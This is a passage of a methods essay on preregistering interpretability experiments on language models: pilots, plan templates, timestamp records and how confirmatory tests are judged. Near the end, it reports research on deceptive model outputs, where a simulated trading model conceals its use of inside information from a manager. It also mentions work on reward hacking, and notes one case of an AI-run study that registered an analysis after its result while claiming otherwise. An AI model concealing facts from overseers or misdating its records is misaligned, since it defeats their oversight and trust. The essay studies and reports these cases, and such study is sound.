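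Harder problems tended to have less direct paths before the correction for response length, but more direct paths after it in all three domains. A pilot that used raw directness could therefore have counted against a hypothesis that the corrected measure supports. The correction is justified whatever the pilot finds, but a researcher who adds it only after a disappointing result has changed the measure post hoc. The plan should also specify the formula, since there are several ways to correct for length. Gjølbye and colleagues also tried other formulas and compared responses of similar length.

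The corrected results depend on the domain. In programming, the median correlation between difficulty and directness was +0.41 for the reasoning models and −0.04 for the others. The figures were +0.05 and −0.11 in mathematics, and +0.26 and +0.24 in satisfiability. A pilot on satisfiability would have found almost no difference between the two groups of models, while a pilot on programming would have found a large one. The claim that reasoning models "move differently" is well supported for programming but has weak or no support in the other two domains.

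Length can affect other measures of shape. In *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026) counted how many independent directions account for most of a trajectory's variation. On 86 maths problems, this count separated hard problems from easy ones in three sizes of Qwen2.5, with scores of 0.90 to 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But *n* states can vary in at most *n* − 1 directions, and a longer response has more chances to move in new ones. The reason the count tracks difficulty may not matter if the goal is only prediction. To interpret a higher count as a sign of more complex reasoning, a researcher would first have to show that the count predicts difficulty among responses of equal length.

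Trajectories across layers avoid this problem because every prompt passes through the same number of layers. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) used 150 short prompts and three small models. Trajectories turned by an average of 0.71–0.83 radians per layer for reasoning and analogy prompts, but by only 0.27–0.31 for small variations in wording. The effects disappeared when they shuffled the layers or used an untrained model.

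These controls show that the curvature depends on what the model learned, but not that it measures reasoning, because the prompt groups also differ in content and form. A stricter test would compare prompts of the same length and vocabulary that differ only in whether they require a reasoning step.

### Natural Ungrokking: a failed pilot before a successful grid

*Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) studied a trajectory across training checkpoints. A model with 11.5 million parameters learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she", and scored 0.94 on new examples early in training. By the end of the run it scored close to zero, although its training data still contained evidence for the rule. It still handled sentences with boys' names, where the rule gives "he", which is also the more common pronoun.

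Their pilot tested whether the amount of training data per parameter alone could predict such losses. They predicted losses at 1.5 distinct training tokens per parameter, and the prediction failed. They then proposed that whether a rule survives depends on how often the training text supports it, and that the data budget affects only how far a losing rule falls. They tested this on two corpora and three budgets, with three random seeds per combination.

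All four predictions for the grid passed. The pronoun rule survived in all nine runs on TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories that often supports the rule, and in none of the nine runs on web text. The failed pilot is still evidence that the budget alone doesn't determine whether the rule survives, and the grid results support this, since changing the budget never changed the outcome. Li and Sreedhar changed the hypothesis after the null result, but they registered new predictions and kept the earlier failure in the record.

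The two corpora differ in much more than their support for one rule, so the grid alone could not show the cause. Li and Sreedhar therefore replaced "she" with "he" after girls' names in TinyStories. When they replaced every instance, the rule disappeared in all three runs. Adding supporting sentences to the web text did not bring the rule back, even at three times the density that sustains it in TinyStories.

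They recorded 42 predictions in a ledger, sorted here by topic:

| Predictions about | Passed | Failed | Unscorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data budget alone (pilot) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grid of corpora and budgets | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Publicly available models | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The frequency a rule needs to survive | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The mechanism of the loss | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Restoring the rule | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Destroying the rule | 3 | 0 | 2 |
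| The timing of restoration | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Destroying a second rule | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| New kinds of sentences | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 22 | 12 | 8 |

They had also named in advance seven results that would count heavily against a whole group of predictions. Two of these occurred, including the failure to restore the rule.

Li and Sreedhar applied the gates even when this meant giving up a success. At a middle dose, replacing "she" with "he" destroyed the rule as predicted, but in two of three runs it also damaged unrelated rules, so they declared those predictions unscorable.

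Two of the 22 passes were for predictions that restoration would fail, one with a tiny dose and one with a late dose. No dose or schedule restored the rule, so these two passes provide little evidence about why dose or timing would matter.

The ledger also limits the preprint's claim that one corpus statistic predicts which rules survive. Both predictions about the ranking of rules by frequency failed. The registered counting method worked badly on web text and found no cases for girls' names, but Li and Sreedhar still scored the predictions as failures. A simpler count fits the results, but they adopted it after seeing the first one fail. They plan to test it on 18 runs that they trained with new seeds and have not examined. For now, the evidence that support matters is much stronger than the evidence that any particular count can predict whether a rule survives.

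They handled another null by registering an extra test. About a third of the restoring sentences had reached the model only after the rule collapsed, so the dose might have come too late. Before training any new models, they added a dated amendment to the plan. They then gave the full dose before the point where the rule usually collapsed. None of the three runs recovered, though one followed the rule perfectly while the dose lasted and lost it afterwards. The extra test made the null more convincing because late dosing could no longer explain it. New tests were also quick to run, at about half an hour each on one graphics processor.

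### Options after a null

A researcher can stop after a null pilot and report only what it supports. A behavioural null supports a claim about performance, such as that going from 4 to 32 loops improves Huginn's score on GSM8K by no more than about three points. After a measurement null with a successful positive control, the researcher can say that the instrument did not detect the predicted pattern in this task-model pair. To claim that the effect is negligible, they must decide beforehand what size would matter and show that the confidence interval excludes it. Neither null supports the claim that the model does not reason internally.

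If the positive control failed, the pilot can't be scored and hardly lowers the probability of the hypothesis. The researcher should repair the test on known cases, as Merin did, and then freeze it. A success on fresh data from the target then supports the original claim in full. Stronger interventions need their own comparison. For example, removing ten directions disturbs a state more than removing one, so the researcher should also test the effect of removing ten random directions.

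Changing the model–task pair is safest after a behavioural null, because researchers can list the next candidates in a written rule and select them by accuracy or by how much they benefit from extra computation. The later claim then applies to pairs that meet those conditions. If researchers change the pair because the predicted pattern was missing, they are selecting on the effect itself, so even a success on fresh data shows only that the mechanism exists in the new pair.

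*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) compares three types of model that search for paths through a graph, and it reports the unsuccessful types too. Two types reason in internal states, and the third, a control, gets extra pause tokens. For each problem, the study makes a twin with two connections swapped, copies a state from the twin's run into the original's, and checks whether the answer changes to the twin's. Only one of the two types that reason in internal states shows strong signs of a repeated search procedure. Because the study reports all three, readers can see that reasoning in internal states does not by itself produce such a procedure.

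Finally, the researcher can proceed with the same pair and report the pilot, which makes sense when the pilot had low power. After a null from a pilot with 20% power, a significant confirmatory result still brings the probability to 93%, almost as high as without the pilot. After a null from a pilot with 80% power, the confirmatory test has only an 18% chance of a significant result. A success would bring the probability to 77%, and a second null would lower it to 4%. If the test succeeds, the researcher can make the registered claim, but has to report the pilot's result, sample size and positive control alongside it so that readers can do the same calculation.

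## Writing and registering the plan

After choosing a model–task pair, the researcher still has many choices to make that could change the verdict. The researcher settles these in the written plan before anyone opens the sealed test set. To find gaps in the plan, the researcher can write the analysis script alongside it, run the script on invented data with one dataset for each possible verdict, and check whether the script needs any decision that the plan leaves out.

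### What the plan has to settle

The plan opens with the claim and the result that would contradict it. *Reviewer and Author Guidelines*, a reusable set of rules for journals that review plans in advance, lists a loose match between hypotheses and tests as a main reason for rejection. The claim "the model reasons in steps" has no obvious test, so the plan could instead claim that the first running total peaks at an earlier layer than the second. A result in which the second total usually peaks first would contradict that claim.

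The plan should then give the pilot history: which pairs the researcher tried, which they rejected and why, how many versions of the prompt they wrote, and whether they looked at the predicted effect. The history should include any early contact with the test material. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) treats such contact strictly, excluding from its headline figures all 99 results from two model pairs that the researchers had examined before registering, even though they had tried only two tasks.

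A model's name alone doesn't identify it precisely. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, asks researchers to record the exact checkpoint of an open-weight model, any quantization (rounding of the parameters to save memory), the decoding settings and the full text of every prompt. Decoding settings control how the model picks each token. With random sampling, the same prompt can produce different texts and therefore different trajectories.

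For layers and token positions, the researcher can register a fixed choice or a rule. A rule such as "use the layer where the probe does best on the 2,000 pilot prompts" is safe because it does not use the sealed data. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) similarly suggests that a plan can state the search range or search method for a learning algorithm's settings. If several settings interest the researcher, they have to name one as the main setting. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) registered a single threshold for its main result and a grid of six as a sensitivity check, so a better result elsewhere in the grid could not be reported as the main result.

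The researcher specifies a probe's type, training data and settings. For an intervention, they specify which part of the model's internal state changes, what replaces it and which output should follow. Both need a baseline that tests the most plausible rival explanation. This could be a random change of the same size for an intervention, or predicting an equally complex value that the problem does not require for a probe.

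The plan needs one primary measure, because two reasonable measures can give opposite impressions of the same data. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from social media research. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least 10 re-posts can be right almost 100% of the time, because few posts get that many, while a model that predicts the number of re-posts explains only about 35% of the variation. The sample size then depends on the smallest effect that would matter, and *Reviewer and Author Guidelines* requires at least a 90% chance of detecting that effect.

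Exclusion rules define what counts as an invalid answer and what happens to it. Thomas and colleagues offer a template in which a researcher might allow one rerun with identical settings before dropping the item, and would also state the rate of invalid answers at which they would abandon the model. Valid answers should not be rerun, and *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) rules out repeating any run that produced a valid verdict. A replacement rule states which item or model, if any, replaces one that drops out.

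The same preprint counts a hypothesis as supported if the p-value is below 0.05 and the difference has the predicted direction, and as not supported otherwise. This rule leaves little room for interpretation, but it puts a precise estimate of zero in the same category as a study too small to show whether there is an effect. A better plan has four verdicts (pass, fail, unclear and unscorable) and includes the sentence that the paper will use for each.

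The code also has to match the registered rule. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), a study of AI agents that modify themselves, the script that computed the verdict departed from the rule. The researchers corrected it 42 seconds after recording the verdict. According to their own records, the written rule was two days older, so it was clear which version should count.

Finally, the plan states which amendments remain possible, since research software often breaks. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Patching the Protocol*, describe repairs to three of their own projects, in which a language model proposed rules for tasks such as scheduling:

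- One project had a budget of 50, although any valid solution needed at least 60. Every proposal would have failed, and the researchers could have concluded that language models cannot do the task. A trial run exposed the mistake, and they raised the budget to 100 before collecting data.
- In another, the program crashed after producing 37 pairs of problem sets. They fixed the crash, kept the 37 pairs and published a check that readers can run to confirm that the bug had not affected them.
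- In the third, a bug gave every candidate the same score without any error message. They caught it before collecting data.

Chen and colleagues allow such repairs but forbid changes to criteria, thresholds or scoring once data exist. They suspect that a scoring bug found at that stage would usually be impossible to fix, because no check can correct measurements that were wrong from the start. The rules are sensible, but the evidence for them is three cases that the researchers assessed themselves. They also acknowledge choosing new values, such as the budget of 100, by judgement.

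### A sample plan

In a hypothetical study, a model answers problems such as "Start with 34. Add 8. Subtract 5. Add 3. Reply with the number only." Under the trajectory interpretation, the model computes 42 in earlier layers and 37 in later ones.

Counting how often the first total peaks first would be misleading. The first total depends on two input numbers and the second on three, so a probe that only combines the inputs might detect the first one earlier anyway. The plan therefore adds decoys, which are the totals the same numbers would give if the first two operations were swapped (34 − 8 = 26, then 26 + 5 = 31). Half the problems use the swapped form, so each kind of total is needed in one half and serves as a decoy in the other.

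| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In Model A, on these problems, the first needed total peaks at an earlier layer than the second more often than the first decoy peaks before the second |
| Contradicting result | A difference clearly below 10 percentage points |
| Pilot history | Four models on two tasks, so eight pairs. Five failed the competence gate, and two gave answers that the program could not score. Nine prompt wordings, compared only on answer format. Predicted order examined only in the remaining pair: +16 points on 200 problems |
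| Model and prompt | Model A, exact revision and prompt file attached; 16-bit numbers, no quantization; always the most probable token |
| Layers and position | All 32 layers, at the last token of the prompt |
| Probes | Four linear classifiers per layer, one for each total under each order of operations, trained on 8,000 pilot problems and then frozen |
| Primary measure | Share of problems with the needed totals in the predicted order, minus the same share for the decoys. A value peaks where its probe gives it the highest probability. Two peaks at the same layer count as out of order |
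| Sample | The first 1,000 correctly answered problems from a sealed list of 1,400, with number combinations that are new to the study |
| Competence gate | At least 300 of 400 separate problems correct |
| Positive control | When the model writes out its totals, probes of the same kind favour the needed total over its decoy just before the model writes it, in at least 160 of 200 problems |
| Exclusions | Wrong or unreadable answers. The next problem on the list takes their place. No reruns |
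| Replacement model | None |
| Pass | The 95% interval lies above 10 points: "The needed totals peak in the predicted order more often than the decoys. This does not show that the model uses them." |
| Fail | The interval lies below 10 points: "Any such difference is smaller than 10 points." |
| Unclear | The interval includes 10 points: "The data do not settle whether the difference reaches 10 points." |
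| Unscorable | The gate or control fails, or the list yields fewer than 1,000 correct answers: "This study did not test the claim." |
| Amendments | Before anyone opens the list, any change with a date and a reason. Afterwards, only repairs that leave the measure and the decision rule alone, with a check that readers can run |

If the needed totals and the decoys differ on the order in half of the problems, the standard error is about 2.2 points. A true difference of 20 points then passes more than 99% of the time, and a true difference of zero fails more than 99% of the time. A true difference of 15 points passes only about 63% of the time, and the result is nearly always unclear when it doesn't pass. Raising the 63% pass rate to 90% would take about 2,000 problems.

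The plan's positive control shows that the probes can distinguish a needed total from a decoy, but it doesn't show that the peaks reveal the order in which a model computed two totals. A reviewer could ask for a second control, in which the researcher adds a signal for each total to stored pilot states at known layers and checks whether the analysis recovers the order.

### Two published templates

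Vaccaro's template is for experiments that treat AI agents as participants, for example in economic games. Researchers disclose the technical settings, how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they tested during development, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Trying fifteen prompts is not misconduct, but readers need to know about it because the registered prompt may be the one that produced the expected pattern.

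A researcher who wants to claim that a result holds across models has to list every model beforehand and report the results for each. The template also allows staged designs with rules fixed in advance, such as switching to harder items if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

To show what an undisclosed search can do, Vaccaro tested whether an initial number biases a model's later estimates, as it does people's. The bias index ranged from below zero to above 1 across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings, while people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could have reported a human-like bias, no bias or a reversed one by choosing which combinations to report.

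Hofman and colleagues' protocol for models that predict an outcome has two forms. Researchers complete the first before training any model, recording the research question, the outcome and predictors, the data, the metrics and the baselines. They complete the second after training but before testing, recording the final method, any earlier access to the test data, and any changes since the first form.

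Hofman and colleagues tried the protocol with six PhD students who do machine learning research. In 90-minute sessions, each student trained a model to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. The data included 12 possible outcomes and 24 possible predictors. The students had received the data beforehand with the outcomes shuffled, so they could inspect each variable without seeing how the predictors related to the outcomes.

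Five of the six students saw benefits in the protocol, and four said it would reduce p-hacking or its equivalent. One registered a method for filling in missing answers and kept to it, even after coming to prefer another during training. Several needed reminders to commit to anything definite. When asked what they would do if test accuracy disappointed them, three described going back to the test data, which the protocol they had just used was meant to prevent. The study had no comparison group and the researchers guided every session, so it shows where people struggle with such forms but not whether the forms improve results.

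For interpretability, the two-form structure matches the split between pilot and confirmatory test, while answers to Vaccaro's questions reveal more about the search. Both templates need additions to cover layers, token positions, probes and positive controls.

Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, used a two-part registration to study whether AI models' stated probabilities match real frequencies. Kato registered the data, prompts, model versions and selection criteria before the pilot, then used code to derive the second registration's settings from the pilot results. One of eight model–dataset pairs scored 0.0128 in the pilot, below the threshold of 0.013, so Kato excluded it. The other seven all gave positive results. Because the rule selected pairs by their pilot effect, these results don't show how often such models would succeed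 in general.

### What each kind of record proves

A registered plan needs evidence of its date. A file hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and almost any edit to the file changes the code. A commit is a saved version in a version-control system such as git. In a Registered Report, reviewers accept the plan before the results exist, and the journal agrees to publish the study regardless of the outcome.

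| Record | What it proves | How a researcher could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| File hash alone | The published plan is the file that the researcher hashed | Write and hash the plan after seeing the result |
| Hash with an outside timestamp | This exact plan existed by that time | Timestamp several plans and reveal one |
| Commit in a private repository | Little, because the researcher controls the dates | Backdate the commit or rewrite the history |
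| Commit on a public host | The plan was on the host when the host logged its arrival | Run the test first |
| Public registry | The plan existed on the registry's date, and readers can find it even if no paper appears | Run the test first, or register several plans and keep some hidden |
| Registered Report | Reviewers judged the plan without seeing the results | Run the test privately before submitting |

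*ContextEcho* (2026) publishes hashes for 15 planning documents but acknowledges that the hashes do not show that the plans preceded the data. The evidence for that order is the dates written in the documents.

Commits are more useful when an outside host logs them. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), an interpretability study of sign errors in mathematics, froze its plan for each of five models and pushed it (uploaded it to a shared repository) before running that model on the held-out data. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) marked its plan as final on 13 October, but the first outside evidence is GitHub's record of a push on 14 October. In the study's first phase, labels and results were in the same push, so the log cannot show which came first. In the second phase, GitHub logged the labels almost nine minutes before the results.

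A researcher may have good reasons to keep the commit history private. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives the identifier of its frozen commit, but its public repository has a fresh history, so readers can't find the commit there. The original history contains test questions that the researchers want to keep out of future training data. Registering file hashes with an outside registry can date the files without revealing their contents. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) did this at four milestones.

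Some researchers also use software to enforce the plan. Kato's code would not collect data unless it ran from the registered version. Such checks prevent accidental changes, but the researcher can switch them off, and they need testing too. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) reports writing a program to enforce its plans and later finding no evidence that the program had ever run.

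When a test is quick to run, any record of the plan is weaker evidence that the plan came first. In *LuthorSQL* (2026), a study of a model that writes database queries, one result followed its registration by three minutes, and another registration was added to the repository together with its results. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), for which an AI agent did most of the research under human direction, reports a worse case. One analysis was registered a day after its result existed, in a document that claimed the registration came first. The researchers disclosed these problems themselves, and readers could easily have missed them otherwise.

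A timestamp cannot rule out an earlier private run. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) obtained two independent kinds of timestamp for every sealed file, and most of the files have proofs in the Bitcoin blockchain. It still concedes that a dishonest researcher could have queried the model in secret. Registered Reports cannot rule this out either. For existing data, *Reviewer and Author Guidelines* asks for evidence that the researchers have had no access, such as their own statement or a letter from an independent gatekeeper, but an open-weight model has no gatekeeper to write that letter.

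The best protection is to make the test depend on something that nobody knows at registration. For a general claim, this can be a future model. For a claim about an existing model, the researcher can register the program that generates the test problems and name a future public random number as its seed, such as one derived from the first Bitcoin block after a given date. Any earlier runs with other seeds are only pilots, because the test problems are new to everyone. A researcher could still register several plans and report only one, and the method does not work for a fixed dataset.

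Registered Reports also let reviewers correct a poor method before anyone uses it, and a null result cannot prevent publication. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) recommends them for research on language processing, and workshops at the machine learning conference NeurIPS tried the format in 2020 and 2021. Hofman and colleagues consider Registered Reports harder to adopt than simple preregistration, because someone has to find qualified reviewers for every plan.

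### Objections

Some researchers fear that plans are too rigid for a young field. In *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research*, Besançon, Nosek and colleagues (2024) reply that preregistration is "a plan, not a prison". They have often departed from their own plans and reported the changes. But one of them, Miriah Meyer, argues that preregistration does not suit design work, which develops through repeated revision.

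Building a new interpretability tool resembles design work, and researchers can reasonably do it without a plan, but using the tool to test a claim about a model calls for one. If a better probe appears after registration, the researcher still runs the registered one and adds the new one as an exploratory analysis. Running both adds little work when a test takes minutes.

Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that preregistration matters more when experiments are cheap, because researchers can more easily search for a result without reporting the search. This shows that unreported searching is a serious problem, but not that preregistration solves it, because a researcher can also run a cheap, quick test before registering it. Vaccaro argues more convincingly that sharing code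 is not enough, since the code does not show which analyses the researcher tried and dropped.

Plans can also be vague, or researchers can ignore them. Goldacre and colleagues examined 67 clinical trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks. According to the textbook chapter *Pre-registration and Registered Reports*, they found high rates of outcome switching, in which a paper's main outcome differs from the registered one. All five journals endorsed rules against this, but some were reluctant to publish letters pointing out the switches.

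Registration made these switches detectable, but someone still had to compare each paper with its plan. *RegCheck* (2026) presents a tool for this. A plan is also less likely to be vague if researchers write it by answering specific questions, and van Miltenburg and colleagues propose separate sets of questions for different kinds of study.

The most serious objection is that registering a plan does not fix a bad measure. Suppose the sample plan had no decoys, and the probes found the simpler total first in 70% of problems whatever the model did. A test that only required a rate above 50% would pass almost every time, and the registration would make the result look more trustworthy. Hofman and colleagues accept that preregistration does not address this kind of problem. Reviewers of a Registered Report might catch it in time, and a positive control or a well-chosen baseline can expose it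 in any study.

### Evidence that preregistration changes results

Vaccaro, summarizing research in psychology, reports that preregistered studies tend to find smaller effects and more null results than other studies. One would expect this if preregistration limits selective analysis and reporting. But researchers chose whether to preregister, and Hofman and colleagues note that those who do may already be more careful. They may also study different questions. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the difference preregistration caused.

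In medicine, the clearest benefit of registration is that it helps researchers find unpublished studies. *Pre-registration and Registered Reports* describes how researchers were able to document publication bias in trials of depression treatments because the registry listed trials that never appeared in journals. But registration alone does not make researchers follow their plans, as the outcome switching found by Goldacre and colleagues shows.

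Machine learning seems to have no comparison of registered and unregistered studies yet. The closest evidence is the next-model experiment by Thomas and colleagues, but it cannot separate the effect of registration from that of retesting lucky results on a new model. Some registered studies do report failures, as in Li and Sreedhar's ledger, and the study of physics-inspired compression states a negative result in its title. Nobody knows whether these researchers would have reported the failures without registration.

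An experiment could answer this at modest cost. Many teams would receive the same open-weight model and question, and a random half would have to register a plan before testing. The organizers would know the right answer, for example because they had trained the model to compute in a certain way, so they could count how many teams in each group got it wrong.

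## Running, reporting and judging the confirmatory test

A researcher can open a sealed test set only once, so a wrong file or a crash halfway through can waste it. Before the run, the researcher should check everything they can without seeing the data.

### Checks that leave the data sealed

Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, tested an intervention on how language models decide whether to use external tools. Given a request, a model could call a tool, ask for missing information, answer directly or say it could not help. A common error was calling a tool when the model should have said it could not help. Li and Li trained a probe to detect this error in the model's internal state. When the probe fired, they reran the request and added a vector to that state to steer the model towards the right response.

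The sealed test covered three open-weight models and 548 requests. Before opening the requests, Li and Li used a program to check the file hashes, the exact model and software versions, the settings, the order of the conditions and the format of the records. It also checked that the output folder was empty. The program then logged the access and ran the test once. For comparison, the run included 59 random vectors of the same size as the chosen one.

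The run on Qwen3-4B stopped before finishing every condition. Li and Li declared it void, restarted once from the beginning and kept a record of the failed attempt. The restart did not compromise the test because nobody had seen a result.

In Qwen3-8B, the intervention moved 52 of 87 errors away from the tool call, and 38 of those 52 (73%) ended at the right response. The share was 58% (37 of 64) in Qwen3-4B and 63% (17 of 27) in Gemma-2-9B. No random vector did as well as the chosen one in any model. But the plan also required the 95% interval around this share to lie above 50%, and only Qwen3-8B met that condition, with an interval of 60% to 85%. Li and Li therefore claim a repair only in Qwen3-8B. They estimate that if the true share is 58%, showing that it exceeds 50% would take about 245 moved errors.

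One of their registered conditions could not have failed. The plan allowed the intervention to spoil at most 5% of correct decisions, and it calculated the upper limit on that rate with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data. In Qwen3-8B, the intervention spoiled none of 211 correct decisions. Resampling data with no failures always gives a limit of zero, however small the sample is. Li and Li disclose this and give an exact limit of 1.4%, which does not change the verdict. But the probe fired on only six of the 211 decisions, so for decisions the intervention acts on, the data rule out only damage rates above 39%. Testing the rule on six invented decisions before freezing the plan would have exposed the problem.

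Such checks can confirm that a run follows the plan, but the software may still contain an error that affects every run. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, studied harnesses, meaning the prompts, token limits, retry rules and answer-reading code around a model. An automatic search had found a harness that seemed to improve a small model, and the improvement appeared again on a second set of questions. A later audit inspected the inputs, counted the prompt tokens and compared the model with trivial baselines, and found that the software had been sending the model the reference answer to every question. The second set could not have revealed this, because every call contained the same leak.

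Xu and Chen then inserted known defects into the software one at a time. In 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate, repeating the test through the same software reproduced the distorted result. A confirmatory test on fresh data can therefore confirm a result caused by a software error, so someone should read a sample of the model's actual inputs before the run.

### Six predictions for five models

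*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* studies a mistake in which a language model writes a wrong plus or minus sign and then does the rest of the calculation correctly. The two tasks were determinants of 4 × 4 matrices and integration by parts. The researchers replayed each model's own solution up to the sign and measured the lead, which is the model's score in logits for the sign it wrote minus its score for the other sign. A lead of one logit makes the written sign 2.7 times as probable as the other.

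Their intervention, called steering, uses a "sign direction" *d*, a vector of length 1 computed from the model's output matrix. Moving a state along *d* raises the score for minus and lowers the score for plus. The researchers replaced the output *h* of a chosen layer with *h* − *α*(*h* · *d*)*d*. A dose of *α* = 1 removes the part of *h* along *d*, and a dose of 3 reverses that part and doubles it. The sign "flips" if the other sign then scores higher.

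The researchers chose the layers and the numeric bars on 1,000 pilot cases and kept 2,253 cases for the test. For each model, they locked the plan, the test cases and the list of layers. They wrote the plans one after another over about two weeks and used results from earlier models to set bars for later ones. The table gives each bar, followed by the result on the test cases. Where a cell has two bars, the first is for determinants and the second for integrals.

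| Prediction | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-2.5-72B | Gemma-3-27B | Mistral-Small-24B | Phi-4-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In this share of errors, the lead peaks in a late layer | ≥60%: 79% | ≥60%: 61% | ≥50%, ≥50%: 43%, 40% (near-miss) | ≥40%, ≥60%: 52%, 56% (near-miss) | ≥80%, ≥95%: 95%, 92% (pass) |
| 2. The chosen layers push towards the written sign | Above 0: +1.07, +1.72 | Above 0: +0.47, +0.57 | Above 0: +0.91, −0.35 (near-miss) | Above 0 at layers 37 and 38, below 0 at 36: met | Above 0: +1.67, +1.16 |
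| 3. The sign direction separates minus from plus | ≥70% of pairs: 80% | Minus lower: reversed (miss) | Minus lower: mostly reversed (near-miss) | Minus higher: met | A different test: met |
| 4. Removing the direction or the layers' contribution lowers the lead | Falls with dose: met | Falls with dose: met | By ≥1.5: 1.24 (near-miss) | By ≥0.30: 0.32 | By ≤1.0: 0.19 |
| 5. An intervention affects correct answers as registered | ≤5% change: 0% | <3% change: 1% | Bar withdrawn before the test | ≥40% change: 74% | Errors instead, ≤10% flip: at most 3% |
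| 6. Steering acts on errors | Lead falls: met, 44% flip (exploratory) | Lead falls: met, 24% flip | ≥5% flip: 27% | ≥20% flip on determinants: 58% | ≤10% flip: 4% |

For Phi, predictions 4 to 6 were that the interventions would have almost no effect. The researchers count 23 of 29 predictions as confirmed, five as near-misses and one as a miss. A separate plan for Llama on integrals had 12 more thresholds, and the results met 11. The 29 exclude that plan, although the abstract's most striking result, 13 of 14 errors flipped, comes from Llama on integrals.

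The total is hard to interpret because the predictions differ so much. For the fourth, the researchers removed the contribution of several layers at once in three models, but only the sign direction in the other two. They also set its passing thresholds separately for each model, so a fall of 1.24 logits narrowly missed in Gemma while a fall of 0.32 passed in Mistral. In the main text, they describe the Mistral effect as close to null.

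The verdicts are not fully consistent either. A reversed order counted as a miss for Qwen but a near-miss for Gemma. Phi fell short of one of its two bars for the first prediction but still passed because its plan pooled the tasks. Mistral fell short of one of two as well but got a near-miss. The count of 23 also includes Llama's result for the sixth prediction, which the researchers added later and label exploratory. Without it, the count is 22 of 28.

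### What the misses did to the causal claim

The title claims that knowing where a model makes a decision does not guarantee that an intervention there can change it. One counterexample is enough to support this, and Phi is one. Its errors peaked late even more consistently than those of the other models, yet steering flipped only 4% of them. Steering did lower Phi's lead by 8.0 logits on average, but the median lead on determinant errors was 17.8 logits, so most signs did not change. The misses in Gemma and Qwen do not affect this result, which holds for the registered doses.

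The misses matter more for the claim that steering works in the other four models. For Gemma, the preprint gives two accounts of which layers the researchers had locked. The main text names layers 58 and 60. According to the preregistration appendix, they had locked 55 and 58, and identified 58 and 60 only from the test data. Gemma's 18 flips under the sixth prediction equal the total from a steering run at layers 58 and 60, so if the appendix is right, Gemma's only pass is exploratory. Readers can check the locked file in the public repository.

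Llama's steering result in the table is also exploratory, so Mistral and Qwen are the only models there with a registered steering success at undisputed layers. Qwen's criterion required only that the lead fall, not that any case flip. The evidence for a real effect is still good, because a random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 cases across all the models. But the registered evidence is narrower than "four of five models" suggests.

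The fourth prediction narrowly failed in Gemma, which weakens another claim, that the chosen layers are necessary for the written sign. On the test cases, removing five layers together had a large effect in Llama on both tasks and in Qwen on determinants. In Gemma, the effect was large only on pilot data.

The third prediction failed for Qwen because the sign direction separated the cases at layer 79 but not at the registered layers, 75 and 78. The researchers attribute this to redundancy between layers. That explanation may be right, but it came from the test data, so it needs to be tested on new cases.

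The same is true of their proposal for what makes a model steerable. They suggest that a model is easier to steer if its layers always push towards minus, and harder if they amplify whichever sign the model favors. They did not register this rule, and their results fit it poorly. They call Llama a pure amplifier and Qwen the purest case of a fixed push, yet the intervention flipped more errors in Llama than in Qwen on both tasks.

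Saying that steering "flips errors" also overstates its effect. On determinants, the dose that flipped Llama's wrong minus signs also flipped 131 of 138 correct minus signs, but none of 72 correct plus signs. The researchers conclude that the direction encodes "minus" rather than "mistake". They could see this only because they also ran the intervention on correct answers.

### Two ways to treat deviations

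Xu and Chen registered four studies of harnesses. In the fourth, they varied the mix of answers in the data used for the search, to find out why some searches had ended with harnesses that nearly always gave the same answer. They failed to commit their "render hashes" before the first replication call. These hashes presumably fix the exact text sent to the models. They recorded this deviation after they knew the results, and they treat every result of the fourth study as descriptive. The other three studies keep their status.

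The strict treatment sacrificed little in this case. All eight intervals for the contrasts in balanced accuracy, which gives both answers equal weight, included zero, so the study would not have settled much anyway. Strictness also prevents researchers from deciding that their own deviations are harmless. But a researcher who expects to lose a whole study over one missing file has a reason not to report it.

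Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, judged each deviation separately. The preprint reports five experiments on whether deceptive-looking answers from two open-weight models have a deceptive cause. In the third, a simulated trading system has used inside information, and a manager asks about it. Shkolnikov measured how strongly the model preferred to conceal the source, depending on whether the manager already knew it. An appendix lists each departure with its resolution and its effect on the interpretation:

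- In the third experiment, checks suggested that the models had not properly registered who would profit from concealment. Shkolnikov reports the comparison that depends on profit but does not interpret it as evidence about profit.
- An earlier report of the third experiment gave the effect of the manager's knowledge only for cases where concealment had no financial consequence. The registered comparison covered all cases, and Shkolnikov restored it as the primary one.
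- Shkolnikov did not preregister the fourth experiment and settled its analysis rules after data collection had begun. It therefore does not count as confirmatory.
- The first run of the fifth experiment failed its checks. Shkolnikov kept it on record as a failed run and revised the instrument.

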